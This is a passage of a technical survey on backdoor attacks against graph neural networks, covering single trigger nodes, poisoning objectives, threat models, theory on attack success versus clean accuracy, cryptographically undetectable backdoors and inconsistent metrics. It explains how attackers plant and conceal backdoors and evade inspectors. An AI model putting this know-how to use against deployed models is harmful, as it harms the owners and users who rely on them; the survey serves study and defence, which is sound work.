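# Backdoor attacks on graph models through a single trigger node: attack success, clean accuracy and concealment

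## How a backdoor in a graph model works

In a backdoor attack, a machine-learning model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose when a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. Some models learn from graphs, which are networks of linked items, or nodes, such as papers that cite one another or accounts that follow one another. In these models, the trigger can be a small group of extra nodes or a single one. The attacker links this trigger node to a victim node, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, and the model then puts the victim node in the target class, a label the attacker picked beforehand. On a social network that screens for fake accounts, the victim node might be a fake account, the target class "genuine", and the trigger node an extra account that follows it.

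### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes. Most graph models also need a list of numbers for each node, called its features. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) used a citation graph called Cora, which has since become a standard test case. Its nodes are 2,708 papers, its 5,429 edges are citations, and each paper has 1,433 features that record which words occur in it. Every paper belongs to one of seven classes. Training uses the labels of only 20 papers per class, and the model has to infer the others.

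For a graph with $N$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ has $N$ rows and $N$ columns, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 everywhere else. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node. A graph neural network starts from these rows and repeatedly updates each node's row by mixing in the rows of its neighbours, a procedure known as message passing. Kipf and Welling's version, the graph convolutional network or GCN, does the mixing with one formula per layer:

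$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the nodes' vectors after $l$ layers, one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is $X$. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ adds the identity matrix $I$ to the adjacency matrix $A$, so every node also counts as its own neighbour. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix whose $i$-th entry is the sum of row $i$ of $\tilde{A}$, which is the number of links of node $i$ plus one. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that the model learns in training, which are the same for all nodes. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

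It helps to write the formula out for a single node $v$:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v\,\tilde{d}_u}}\; h_u^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

The sum runs over $v$ and its neighbours, and $\tilde{d}_u$ is the entry for node $u$ in $\tilde{D}$. If a victim node has three neighbours with three links each, and an attacker attaches a trigger node with no other links, the victim's $\tilde{d}$ becomes 5 and the trigger node's is 2. In the victim's sum, the trigger node gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.32. Each old neighbour gets $1/\sqrt{20}$, about 0.22, and the victim's own features get 0.20. A trigger node with one link can therefore outweigh each genuine neighbour in the first layer, because the normalisation gives more weight to nodes with few links.

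A typical node classifier stacks two such layers and ends with a softmax, which turns each node's final row into probabilities over the classes. After $k$ layers, a node's prediction depends on everything within $k$ steps of it and nothing further away. A trigger node can therefore affect only predictions within $k$ steps, but in a two-layer model these include the predictions for the victim's neighbours.

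This averaging is useful on graphs with homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to have similar features or the same label. It also makes the model vulnerable to attack. Adding a node appends one row and one column to $A$ and one row to $X$, and whoever adds the node chooses their entries.

### The tasks, and graphs that carry text

Node classification means predicting the missing labels in a graph like Cora. In link prediction, the model predicts whether two unconnected nodes should have an edge between them, as when a social network suggests friends. In *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks*, Sun, Dai and Wu (2024) describe a common design in which a two-layer GCN computes a vector for every node, and the model turns the inner product of two nodes' vectors (large when they point the same way) into a probability that the link exists.

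Recommender systems can use the same kind of model. In *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat users and items as nodes of one graph, with an edge for each user-item interaction. The model computes a vector for each node, scores user-item pairs by the similarity of their vectors, and ranks the items by score.

In a text-attributed graph, each node carries text, such as a paper's title and abstract, which a language model turns into numerical features. Because text from any field becomes the same kind of feature vector, a model can apply what it learned on one graph to another. *GraphCLIP* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to build a graph foundation model, which is pre-trained on many graphs and then adapted to a task with few examples.

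Prompt tuning adapts a model with little computation. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a small vector, the prompt, which the system adds to each node's features. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes how GraphCLIP then classifies nodes. A language model converts a short written description of each label into a vector, and each node receives the label whose vector is closest to the node's own vector.

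### The stages of an attack

The usual attack works through the training data. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe the steps for node classification in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*. The attacker first chooses a target class and builds a trigger, which is either fixed or generated for each node by a small neural network. The attacker then attaches the trigger to some of the training nodes and labels them with the target class, regardless of their true class. The model's owner unknowingly trains on the altered data. At test time, the attacker attaches the trigger to a victim node, and the model assigns that node to the target class.

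Nothing unusual has to happen in training for this to work. In Dai and colleagues' formulation the model ends up with the weights

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{v_i \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(G_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(a(G_i, g_i)),\, y_t\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $G_i$ is the part of the graph around node $v_i$ that its prediction depends on, and $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers. The first sum covers the ordinary labelled nodes $V_L$ with their labels $y_i$. The second covers the poisoned nodes $V_P$, where $a(G_i, g_i)$ is the neighbourhood with trigger $g_i$ attached and $y_t$ is the target class. Training lowers the total, and since the poisoned nodes have little in common except the trigger, the easiest way to lower the second sum is to link the trigger to the target class. One set of weights has to serve both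 sums, which is where the possible conflict between a strong backdoor and a healthy model comes from.

Researchers judge the outcome by two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen answer. Clean accuracy (CA) is the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants a high CA as well as a high ASR, because an owner who tests the model on clean data would probably discard one that performs badly. Attackers also want concealment, which means the trigger is hard for an inspector with given data and tools to find.

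In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested whether the trigger alone could fool a model without poisoned training data. They used a set of Twitter accounts, where the attacker wants fake users to pass as genuine. A clean model already mistook 19% of the fake accounts for genuine ones. The figure was 24% with the trigger only in the test graphs, 28% with it only in the training graphs, and 82% with it in both. The attack therefore works mostly because the model learns to associate the trigger with genuine accounts, at least for the random triggers tested.

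The attack needs small changes for the other tasks. In link prediction, Sun and colleagues connect a single trigger node to both nodes of some unlinked pairs in the training graph and mark those pairs as "linked", the attacker's chosen answer. At test time, connecting the trigger node to both nodes of another unlinked pair should make the model predict a link between them. In recommendation, Li and colleagues connect one fake user to all the items the attacker wants to promote, so that these items rank higher in the recommendations for a chosen group of users.

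### What the attacker can change

Results from different papers are hard to compare unless the reader knows what each attacker had access to. Three threat models recur in work on graph backdoors.

With *poisoned training data*, the attacker alters the data and someone else trains the model. Dai and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the training graph and add triggers and false labels to a limited number of nodes, but who does not know the model's architecture. They consider this realistic for social networks, where many labels of malicious users come from other users' reports and an attacker can register fake accounts. In a stricter version, called a "clean-label" attack, the attacker cannot falsify labels. In *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026), for example, the attacker inserts small subgraphs and trigger phrases into a public text-attributed graph, and the victim assigns the labels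 afterwards.

With a *tampered component*, the attacker does the training and supplies part of the finished system. This may be a whole pre-trained model, as in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025), where the attacker releases a backdoored model for others to build on. It may also be much smaller. *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (2024) keeps the pre-trained model clean and frozen, and the attacker supplies a malicious prompt and the classifier on top of it. Xue and colleagues likewise imagine an attacker who publishes a backdoored prompt on an open platform. This attacker fully controls prompt tuning and knows the labelled data and even the texts the model will later process. The attacker is more limited at test time, able to write a node's text but not to set its features directly, because the system converts text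 to features internally. Earlier graph attacks largely stopped working when Xue and colleagues tried them under this restriction, without optimising the trigger nodes' features.

With a *fixed model*, the attacker can read the weights but not alter them, and has no part in the training. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, use the weights to work out features for a trigger node that will push any node connected to it towards the target class. This attack skips the usual poisoning and training stages. Clean accuracy cannot fall as long as no trigger node is in the graph, since the model is the one its owner trained, whereas in the other two threat models the attack has to avoid lowering it.

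The attack plants nothing in the model and exploits a weakness that was already there, so it is arguably less a backdoor than an adversarial example, an input altered to fool an honestly trained model. Chen and colleagues still call it a backdoor because the same trigger node is meant to work on every node in the graph and to produce a label chosen in advance. The distinction seems fair, since most earlier attacks on graph models computed a separate change for each victim and accepted any wrong label.

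### From stickers to single nodes

The idea came from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered users who pay someone else to train a model or who download a ready-made one. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier on data that included images with one bright pixel in the corner and a false label. Its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a model without a backdoor, but it gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of images with the pixel. They also trained detectors for American traffic signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored detectors classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones, depending on the sticker. When Gu and colleagues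 put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Their digit experiments also gave an early sign that the attacker's two aims can conflict. As they raised the proportion of backdoored images in the training data, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose.

Two groups followed with attacks on graph models in 2020. Zhang and colleagues attacked graph classification, in which the model labels a whole graph, such as the network of accounts around one Twitter user. Their trigger was a random subgraph, which they inserted by picking some of a graph's nodes at random and replacing the connections among them with a randomly drawn pattern. In their standard setting on Twitter, the pattern covered about 13 nodes (a fifth of the average graph), and they poisoned 5% of the training graphs. The attack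 success rate was 82%, and accuracy on clean graphs was 69%, compared with 71% for a model trained without poisoning.

Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, replaced the random pattern with a generated one. Their attack, GTA, trains a small network to generate a trigger, both connections and features, that fits a given piece of the input graph. The attacker alternates between improving this generator and adjusting the weights of a pre-trained model so that it still handles clean graphs as before, and then releases the model. GTA also extends to node classification. On a graph of Bitcoin transactions, it reached an ASR of 89.7% with a clean accuracy drop of 0.9 percentage points. On a graph of Facebook pages, it reached 69.1% with a drop of 2.4 points. Xi and colleagues suspect the weaker result comes from the Facebook features, which can only be 0 or 1 and so leave less room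 for adjustment.

These attacks were effective but needed many poisoned nodes. Dai and colleagues tested them on OGB-arxiv, a large citation graph, with three-node triggers. GTA reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.8% with 2,400 poisoned training nodes, but only 37.4% with 80. A random-subgraph attack reached 75.5% with 2,400 and almost zero with 80. With three nodes per trigger, poisoning 2,400 nodes adds 7,200 nodes to the graph.

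According to Chen and colleagues, limiting the trigger to one node means the attacker takes fewer actions, changes the graph's structure less and has fewer quantities to optimise. In a citation network, the attacker might only need to upload one paper. Li and colleagues point out that older attacks on recommender systems add many fake users, up to 20% of the original user base in one of the attacks they compare, and that message passing spreads the false information to users and items the attacker never meant to affect. Some later attacks add no nodes at all. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes an attack called SPEAR that hides the trigger in the features of existing nodes and leaves the edges unchanged.

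Zhang and colleagues and Xi and colleagues found that the ASR rose with trigger size, the number of nodes in the trigger. In Xi and colleagues' graph-classification tests, going from two nodes to six steadily raised the ASR and lowered clean accuracy by less than 3.6 percentage points. They attribute both effects to the larger pattern, which is easier to distinguish from clean data but takes up more of the model's capacity. If they are right, a smaller trigger should reduce clean accuracy less but be harder to make effective.

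A single node, the smallest possible trigger, has no internal pattern of connections for the model to recognise, so the attack depends almost entirely on the node's features. Choosing them can involve a trade-off between attack success and concealment. Sun and colleagues give their trigger node the features that occur least often in the graph, so that the model can distinguish it from normal nodes. Dai and colleagues point out that in a graph with homophily a defender can look for edges between dissimilar nodes and cut them, and a node with rare features is a likely target.

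## What theory says about the trade-off and the influence of one node

In Dai and colleagues' training objective, the same weights have to serve both clean and poisoned examples. Putting an adjustable weight λ on the loss for the poisoned ones shows when attack success and clean accuracy conflict:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ and $L_{\text{backdoor}}$ are the average losses on the clean and the poisoned examples. An attacker who runs the training can choose λ directly, while one who only poisons data controls it through the number of poisoned examples. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) treats the training set as a mixture in which a share ρ of all examples is poisoned. The average loss is then $(1-\rho)L_{\text{clean}} + \rho L_{\text{backdoor}}$,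 which has the same minimizer as the objective above with $\lambda = \rho/(1-\rho)$. Poisoning 5% of the examples corresponds to a λ of about 0.05, and poisoning 20% to 0.25.

### What raising λ does

If triggered inputs look exactly like clean inputs from a non-target class, no model can classify both as the attacker wants, because it must give both the same probability $p$ of belonging to the target class. With the usual logarithmic loss and a weight of $\lambda$ on the attack term, the objective is $-\ln(1-p) - \lambda \ln p$, which is lowest at $p = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With two classes, the clean inputs keep their correct label and the attack always fails if $\lambda$ is below 1, while the attack always works and all of those clean inputs get the wrong label if $\lambda$ is above 1.

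Most cases lie between this one and perfect separation. Imagine a model that reduces each input to a single score and picks the target class when the score exceeds a threshold. Clean inputs from other classes have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trigger adds δ to the score. The threshold that minimises the clean error rate plus λ times the backdoor error rate is $\delta/2 - (\ln\lambda)/\delta$, with these results:

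| Shift δ from the trigger | λ | Clean inputs wrongly put in the target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 4 | 81% | 97% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

When the two groups overlap, a larger λ increases attack success but greatly reduces clean accuracy. Changing λ has little effect when the groups are far apart, so an attacker gains more from a trigger that separates them than from a larger λ.

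### When a backdoor costs no clean accuracy

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found the exact condition under which a backdoor can leave clean accuracy intact. They assume that the learner picks, from a fixed family of classifiers, one that makes the fewest training errors, and that some classifier in the family labels every input correctly. They also assume that there are two classes, neither very rare, and that the trigger does not change an input's true label.

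Manoj and Blum base their condition on a quantity they call memorisation capacity. It counts how many separate sets of inputs the family can label arbitrarily while still agreeing with the true labels on clean data. Clean data must fall in these sets with probability zero. They prove that a backdoor exists if the capacity is at least one, counting only sets that a permitted trigger can produce. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success, which requires a classifier with no errors on the clean and poisoned training data together. This result does not rule out a backdoor that reduces clean accuracy.

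For a linear classifier, if inputs have $d$ features but clean data occupy only an $s$-dimensional part of that space, the capacity is at least $d - s$, and the attacker can use any of the remaining directions. If the clean data fill a convex region and the classifier is a plane through the origin, the capacity is zero.

The number of poisoned examples the attack needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so their share of the training set can be tiny. This fits the calculation with λ, in which even a very small weight on the backdoor loss is enough when lowering that loss does not raise the clean loss.

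Manoj and Blum do not discuss graphs. Their definitions could apply to graphs if a node's neighbourhood is treated as the input and the attachment of a trigger node as the change to it. But their proof that the attack works requires independently drawn examples, and nodes in one graph share neighbours. Attaching a trigger to one node also changes the inputs of the nodes around it.

*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) gives a simpler bound that does apply to graphs, though for classifying whole molecules. It assumes an idealised model that predicts the target class whenever a molecule contains the trigger and otherwise behaves exactly like a clean model. The added error on clean data is at most the probability that a clean molecule contains the trigger by chance and belongs to another class. If this is true of one clean molecule in a thousand, clean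 accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The same reasoning applies to a trigger node if the model can recognise it perfectly. A trigger node with features that no genuine node has would then not reduce clean accuracy, but one that resembles many genuine nodes could reduce it a lot. Perfect recognition is a strong assumption, however, because a graph convolutional network mixes the trigger node's features with those of the other neighbours.

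Wang and colleagues allow for imperfect recognition. They study two-class problems in which the attacker adds the same vector, the trigger, to each poisoned input. Their main result bounds the expected prediction loss on clean inputs, $r_{\text{clean}}$, and on triggered inputs, $r_{\text{trig}}$. For a loss equal to the absolute error in the predicted probability, the bounds are

$$r_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{r_{\text{mix}} + C h}{1-\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{r_{\text{mix}} + C h}{\rho}$$

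where $r_{\text{mix}}$ is the model's loss on the poisoned mixture it was trained on and $C$ is a constant. The overlap term $h$ is the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the average of its class, measured along the trigger's direction. It shrinks as the trigger gets longer. With $\rho$ at 5%, the same numerator is multiplied by 1.05 for clean inputs and by 20 for triggered ones. A low poisoning rate thus protects clean accuracy and puts attack success at risk, but a small overlap helps both.

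The trigger length needed depends on the data. For Gaussian data that vary in every direction, Wang and colleagues prove that the length must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. As $n$ rises from ten thousand to a million, $\sqrt{\ln n}$ rises only from 3.0 to 3.7. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. "Success" here means that both losses stay within a constant factor of a clean model's loss as $n$ grows, so a successful attack can still reduce accuracy.

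Their experiments on image classifiers are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, raising the pixel value of a square trigger from 15 to 30 increased accuracy on triggered images from 87% to 99% and on clean images from 90% to 93%.

Wang and colleagues' theorems do not cover graphs either. They require the trigger to shift the vector by a constant amount. The vector could stand for a node's representation after message passing, but the shift that a trigger node causes would then vary with the victim's other neighbours.

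Two papers from 2026 study simple models on Gaussian data. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues) fixes the trigger's strength at test time and varies it only in training. In linear models, a stronger training trigger steadily raises clean accuracy, because the poisoned examples become easy to classify and interfere less with the rest. Attack success rises at first, then falls because the model no longer needs to rely much on the trigger's direction to classify those examples. The same pattern appeared in an image network with 5% of the training set poisoned. Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and at test time, so their results do not contradict these. Both papers find that the best direction for a trigger is the one in which clean data vary least.

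Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate clean accuracy and attack success exactly for a single artificial neuron. When the attacker poisons a small share π of one class, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², because the classification margin shrinks for one class and grows for the other by the same amount, and the effects on average accuracy cancel. Accuracy within each class can still change in proportion to π, so a defender who checks each class separately has a better chance of noticing the attack.

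They also compare a linear model with one that adapts an internal feature to the data, as neural networks do. To reach the same attack success rate with a hundredth as many poisoned examples, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about three times as strong against the adaptive one. Linear theory may therefore overstate how conspicuous a trigger has to be.

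*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) deals directly with node classification. It gives guarantees that a prediction will stay the same whatever an attacker does within a set limit. The guarantees hold for very wide graph neural networks and for small changes to the features of existing nodes. In synthetic graphs with poisoned unlabelled nodes, more connections led to more guaranteed predictions when the permitted changes were small and fewer when they were large. The guarantees don't cover an added node, because it also changes the graph's links.

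No theorem here establishes when adding a single node does not reduce clean accuracy. The general results suggest checking whether the node moves its victims to a region that clean nodes rarely reach.

### How much one neighbour counts

A trigger node can move a victim only as far as message passing lets it. In one graph convolution layer with self-loops, trigger node $u$ contributes to victim $v$ with the weight

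$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}$$

where $d_v$ and $d_u$ are the two nodes' numbers of links after the attachment. The table extends the earlier example, where the weight was 0.32, to well-connected victims and shared trigger nodes. "Share" is the trigger node's part of all the weights in the victim's sum, if each old neighbour has three links.

| Victim's old neighbours | Trigger node's links | Weight in one layer | Share in one layer | Weight over two layers |
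|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.32 | 27% | 0.22 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.10 | 3% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.06 | 7% | 0.014 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.0008 |

The last column is the sum over the two routes by which the trigger node's features can reach the victim in two steps. It leaves out the learned weights and the ReLU, and assumes that the trigger node and the victim share no neighbours. *Structack* (2021) traces influence over several layers in the same way.

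A well-connected victim is harder to influence than the trigger node's weight alone suggests. Increasing the number of old neighbours from 3 to 50 cuts that weight to about a third but cuts the trigger node's share to about a tenth, because the old neighbours together contribute much more. In a graph with homophily, most of them belong to the victim's true class, so the trigger has to outweigh their combined contribution.

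Experiments with fake nodes are consistent with this, although these attacks aimed to cause misclassification, not to plant a backdoor. *Cluster Attack* (2021) reports that victims with more links were generally harder to misclassify. *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* (2018) reports the same, but part of that resistance may have come from well-connected nodes being easier to classify to begin with. In one typical run, accuracy before the attack was 78% for nodes with up to five links and 100% for those with more than ten.

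Sharing one trigger node among many victims also weakens its influence on each. With 50 links instead of one, its weight for a victim with three original neighbours falls to a fifth over one layer and to a sixteenth over two. The drop over two layers is larger because the trigger node also averages over its own neighbours, so after the first layer its vector consists largely of the victims' features. This matters for attacks like those of Sun and colleagues and Li and colleagues, which connect one node to many others.

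The attacker can partly compensate. Features about five times as large would restore the one-layer weight, but the attacker cannot use them where features must be 0 or 1 and a budget limits how many can be switched on. With poisoned training data, the model can also learn to respond strongly to the trigger's features, although a trigger node with one link in training and fifty at test time would be weaker than the one the model learned to recognise. If the model is fixed, the attacker can rely only on the choice of features.

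Influence also conflicts with concealment. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures the harm of a new link by multiplying the weight above by the dissimilarity of the two nodes. It proves that, for a one-layer network on a graph with homophily, dissimilar nodes affect the victim more than similar ones among possible neighbours with equally many links. But a defender is also likely to cut links to dissimilar nodes. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025) draws each fake node's number of links from the graph's own distribution to make the node harder to detect, but by the formula, every link beyond the first makes the node less influential.

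These figures change with other ways of combining neighbours. With mean aggregation, every neighbour gets the weight $1/(d_v+1)$, which is 0.20 for the victim with three old neighbours and 0.02 for the one with 50. The trigger node's own number of links doesn't affect this weight, so sharing the trigger among victims doesn't weaken it in one layer. Over two layers, sharing cuts the weight to about a third instead of a sixteenth. This fits a comparison in which *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* gave each fake node about 60 to 75 links. The GCN's normalisation withstood the attack better than one that divides only by the receiving node's number of links.

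With sum aggregation, each neighbour counts fully, however many links a node has. Gosch and colleagues found the fewest guaranteed predictions for the two graph networks that use sum aggregation, but they caution that their method may be less precise for some designs than for others.

Models with attention learn to weight each neighbour using the features of both nodes. In a common version, each neighbour gets a score $s$ and a weight proportional to $e^s$. If a victim's 50 neighbours and the victim itself all score 0, a trigger node with a score of 0 gets 2% of the weight, and one with a score of 4 gets 52%. Attention could therefore let one node dominate even a well-connected victim, if the attacker can find features that score highly. It could also protect the victim, if the model has learned to give little weight to dissimilar neighbours.

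### Undetectability as a game

Cryptographers define a hidden backdoor through a game between an attacker and an inspector. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses the following version.

1. A referee draws a clean model from an agreed collection, the reference distribution.
2. The referee tosses a coin and hands the inspector either this model or a copy to which the attack has added a backdoor.
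3. The inspector examines all the model's weights and guesses which one it is.

The inspector's advantage is $|2\Pr[\text{correct}] - 1|$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient inspector shrinks to zero as the model's layers get wider. The inspector may know the general attack method, but not the trigger, the target class or the attacker's random choices.

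Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that such backdoors exist in networks with a single layer of random weights. The attacker draws the weights with slightly more variation in one secret direction, which involves only a few of the input's coordinates. Finding this direction requires solving sparse PCA, a statistical problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution at the relevant settings. A trigger that pushes an input in the secret direction activates the backdoor.

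Choudhary and colleagues extend the idea to trained image classifiers. They add a pattern along secret directions to some of the weights and cover it with random noise. Their reference distribution consists of copies of the original model with only the noise added. They prove that, under certain conditions, these copies give the same answers as the original. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, which corresponds to 56% correct guesses. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, enough to help an inspector who knows how accurate the original was.

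Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the noisy copies would not arise naturally. Choudhary and colleagues answer that a sound detector must accept any model that behaves exactly like a clean one. The objection still matters in practice, because a platform could reject every model with this kind of noise in its weights and rarely turn away an honest publisher. Eggen and colleagues avoid adding noise by strengthening a direction the model has already learned, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

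These guarantees concern the model's weights, so they do not carry over directly to a visible trigger node. Against Chen and colleagues' attack on a fixed model, every inspector's advantage in the game is exactly zero, but anyone can still examine the trigger node in the graph. Choudhary and colleagues' method might hide a backdoor in the final layers of a graph model, but not the node that activates the backdoor. The method also requires control of the weights, so an attacker who only poisons training data could not use it.

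A version of the game for graphs would need a reference distribution of genuine new nodes and a reason why they are hard to tell from trigger nodes. Sparse PCA is hard partly because there are so many possible secret directions. Cora with one added node has only 2,709 nodes to check, and an inspector with access to the model could remove each in turn and see which predictions change. This search might not identify the trigger node with certainty, because genuine nodes can also change their neighbours' predictions, but it takes so little computation that the attacker cannot rely on the inspector's limited computing power.

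## How attack success and clean accuracy are measured

In theory, the conflict between attack success and clean accuracy depends on how well the trigger separates attacked inputs from clean ones. Testing this requires measuring both attack success and clean accuracy, but researchers' methods vary so much that the same model could get quite different scores in two papers.

### The basic formulas

Let $f_c$ be a clean model, $f_b$ the backdoored one and $y_t$ the target class. $D$ is a set of clean test inputs, $D_{\text{nt}}$ is the part of it whose true class is not $y_t$, and $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger attached. Then

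$$\text{ASR}(f_b) = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{nt}} : f_b(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|D_{\text{nt}}|}$$

$$\text{CA}(f_b) = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : f_b(x) = y\}|}{|D|}$$

$$\text{clean accuracy drop} = \text{CA}(f_c) - \text{CA}(f_b)$$

Papers use different names for these measures. Zhang and colleagues reserve "clean accuracy" for the clean model and call $\text{CA}(f_b)$ "backdoor accuracy". In *GRAFT* (2026), an attack on graph models for hardware security, "backdoor accuracy" means accuracy when triggers are present. The attacker wants backdoor accuracy to be high in Zhang and colleagues' sense and usually low in *GRAFT*'s sense.

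Neither ASR nor clean accuracy is enough alone. Imagine a test set of 700 nodes, 100 in each of seven classes, and three models:

| Model | Correct on 700 clean nodes | Clean accuracy | Triggered nodes put in the target class, out of 600 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 560 | 80% | 90 | 15% |
| Always answers with the target class | 100 | 14% | 600 | 100% |
| Backdoored | 553 | 79% | 540 | 90% |

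The model that always gives the same answer has a perfect ASR, but any owner would reject it. The clean model has no accuracy drop and no backdoor. An attacker would want the third model, although its 90% ASR overstates the backdoor's effect, because the clean model already assigns 15% of the triggered nodes to the target class.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses a stricter ASR. It counts only inputs from outside the target class that the backdoored model classifies correctly before the trigger goes on:

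$$\text{ASR}_{\text{strict}} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{nt}} : f_b(x)=y,\ f_b(T(x))=y_t\}|}{|\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{nt}} : f_b(x)=y\}|}$$

This removes errors the model would make anyway. The always-target model classifies no such input correctly, so the denominator is zero and the model gets no score. The strict version does not show whether the trigger would also have caused a clean model to misclassify the input.

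### Link prediction and recommendation

In link prediction, Sun and colleagues define ASR as the share of unlinked pairs with the trigger that the model predicts to be linked. For clean performance they use the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks pairs. They compare the scores of a real link and a non-existent one $n$ times. If the real link scores higher $n'$ times and the two tie $n''$ times,

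$$\text{AUC} = \frac{n' + 0.5\,n''}{n}$$

The clean model's AUC minus the backdoored model's is the counterpart of the clean accuracy drop. This difference ranged from −1.30 to 0.76 percentage points across their tests, with each value averaged over five runs. A negative value means the backdoored model ranked clean pairs better than the clean model did. Poisoning seems unlikely to improve a model by itself, so differences of about a point may be mostly chance.

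AUC does not detect when a model predicts too many links, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model changes every link probability $p$ to $0.5 + p/2$ and predicts a link whenever the result is at least 0.5. The order stays the same, so the AUC does not fall, but the model now predicts a link for every pair and has an ASR of 100%. An always-target model can therefore pass both tests. Counting false links among clean pairs at the same threshold would reveal the problem, but Sun and colleagues do not list such a count among their measures.

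For recommender systems, Li and colleagues use two measures of attack success. The access rate is the share of target users whom the attack reaches. The coverage rate is the share of the top ten recommendations that are promoted items, averaged over target users. What counts as reaching a user is unclear, since their results section speaks of promoted items appearing in the top ten and their abstract of an exposure of at least 50%. They measure normal performance by the hit rate:

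$$\text{HR@}N = \frac{\text{number of the top } N \text{ items the user actually interacted with}}{N}$$

With $N$ set to 20, the attack's two aims can conflict in this measure. If nine promoted items enter a target user's top 20, at most eleven places remain for items the user would have chosen. A hit rate therefore needs a note on which users it covers and whether the trigger was present.

Li and colleagues compare a clean system with a backdoored one before the trigger goes in. The "decline rate" they print mixes two ways of calculating a drop:

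| Dataset | Clean HR@20 | Backdoored HR@20 | Drop in points | Relative drop | Printed decline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.3412 | 0.3372 | 0.4 | 1.2% | 0.0394 |
| Gowalla | 0.5322 | 0.5157 | 1.65 | 3.1% | 0.0165 |
| Amazon | 0.2013 | 0.1854 | 1.59 | 7.9% | 0.0789 |
| MovieLens | 0.7605 | 0.7484 | 1.21 | 1.6% | 0.0121 |

The printed figure is the absolute drop for Gowalla and MovieLens and the relative drop for Amazon. For Yelp it matches neither. The printed figure for Amazon is almost five times the one for Gowalla, but their absolute drops are about the same.

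### What a clean model does with the trigger

The 700-node example needs the kind of control that Zhang and colleagues ran on Twitter, on graphs of Bitcoin transactions, and on COLLAB, a set of scientists' collaboration networks. The table shows the share of test graphs from other classes that each model put in the target class.

| Model and input | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 40% | 19% | 25% |
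| Backdoored model, no trigger | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Clean model, trigger | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Backdoored model, trigger (ASR) | 78% | 82% | 75% |

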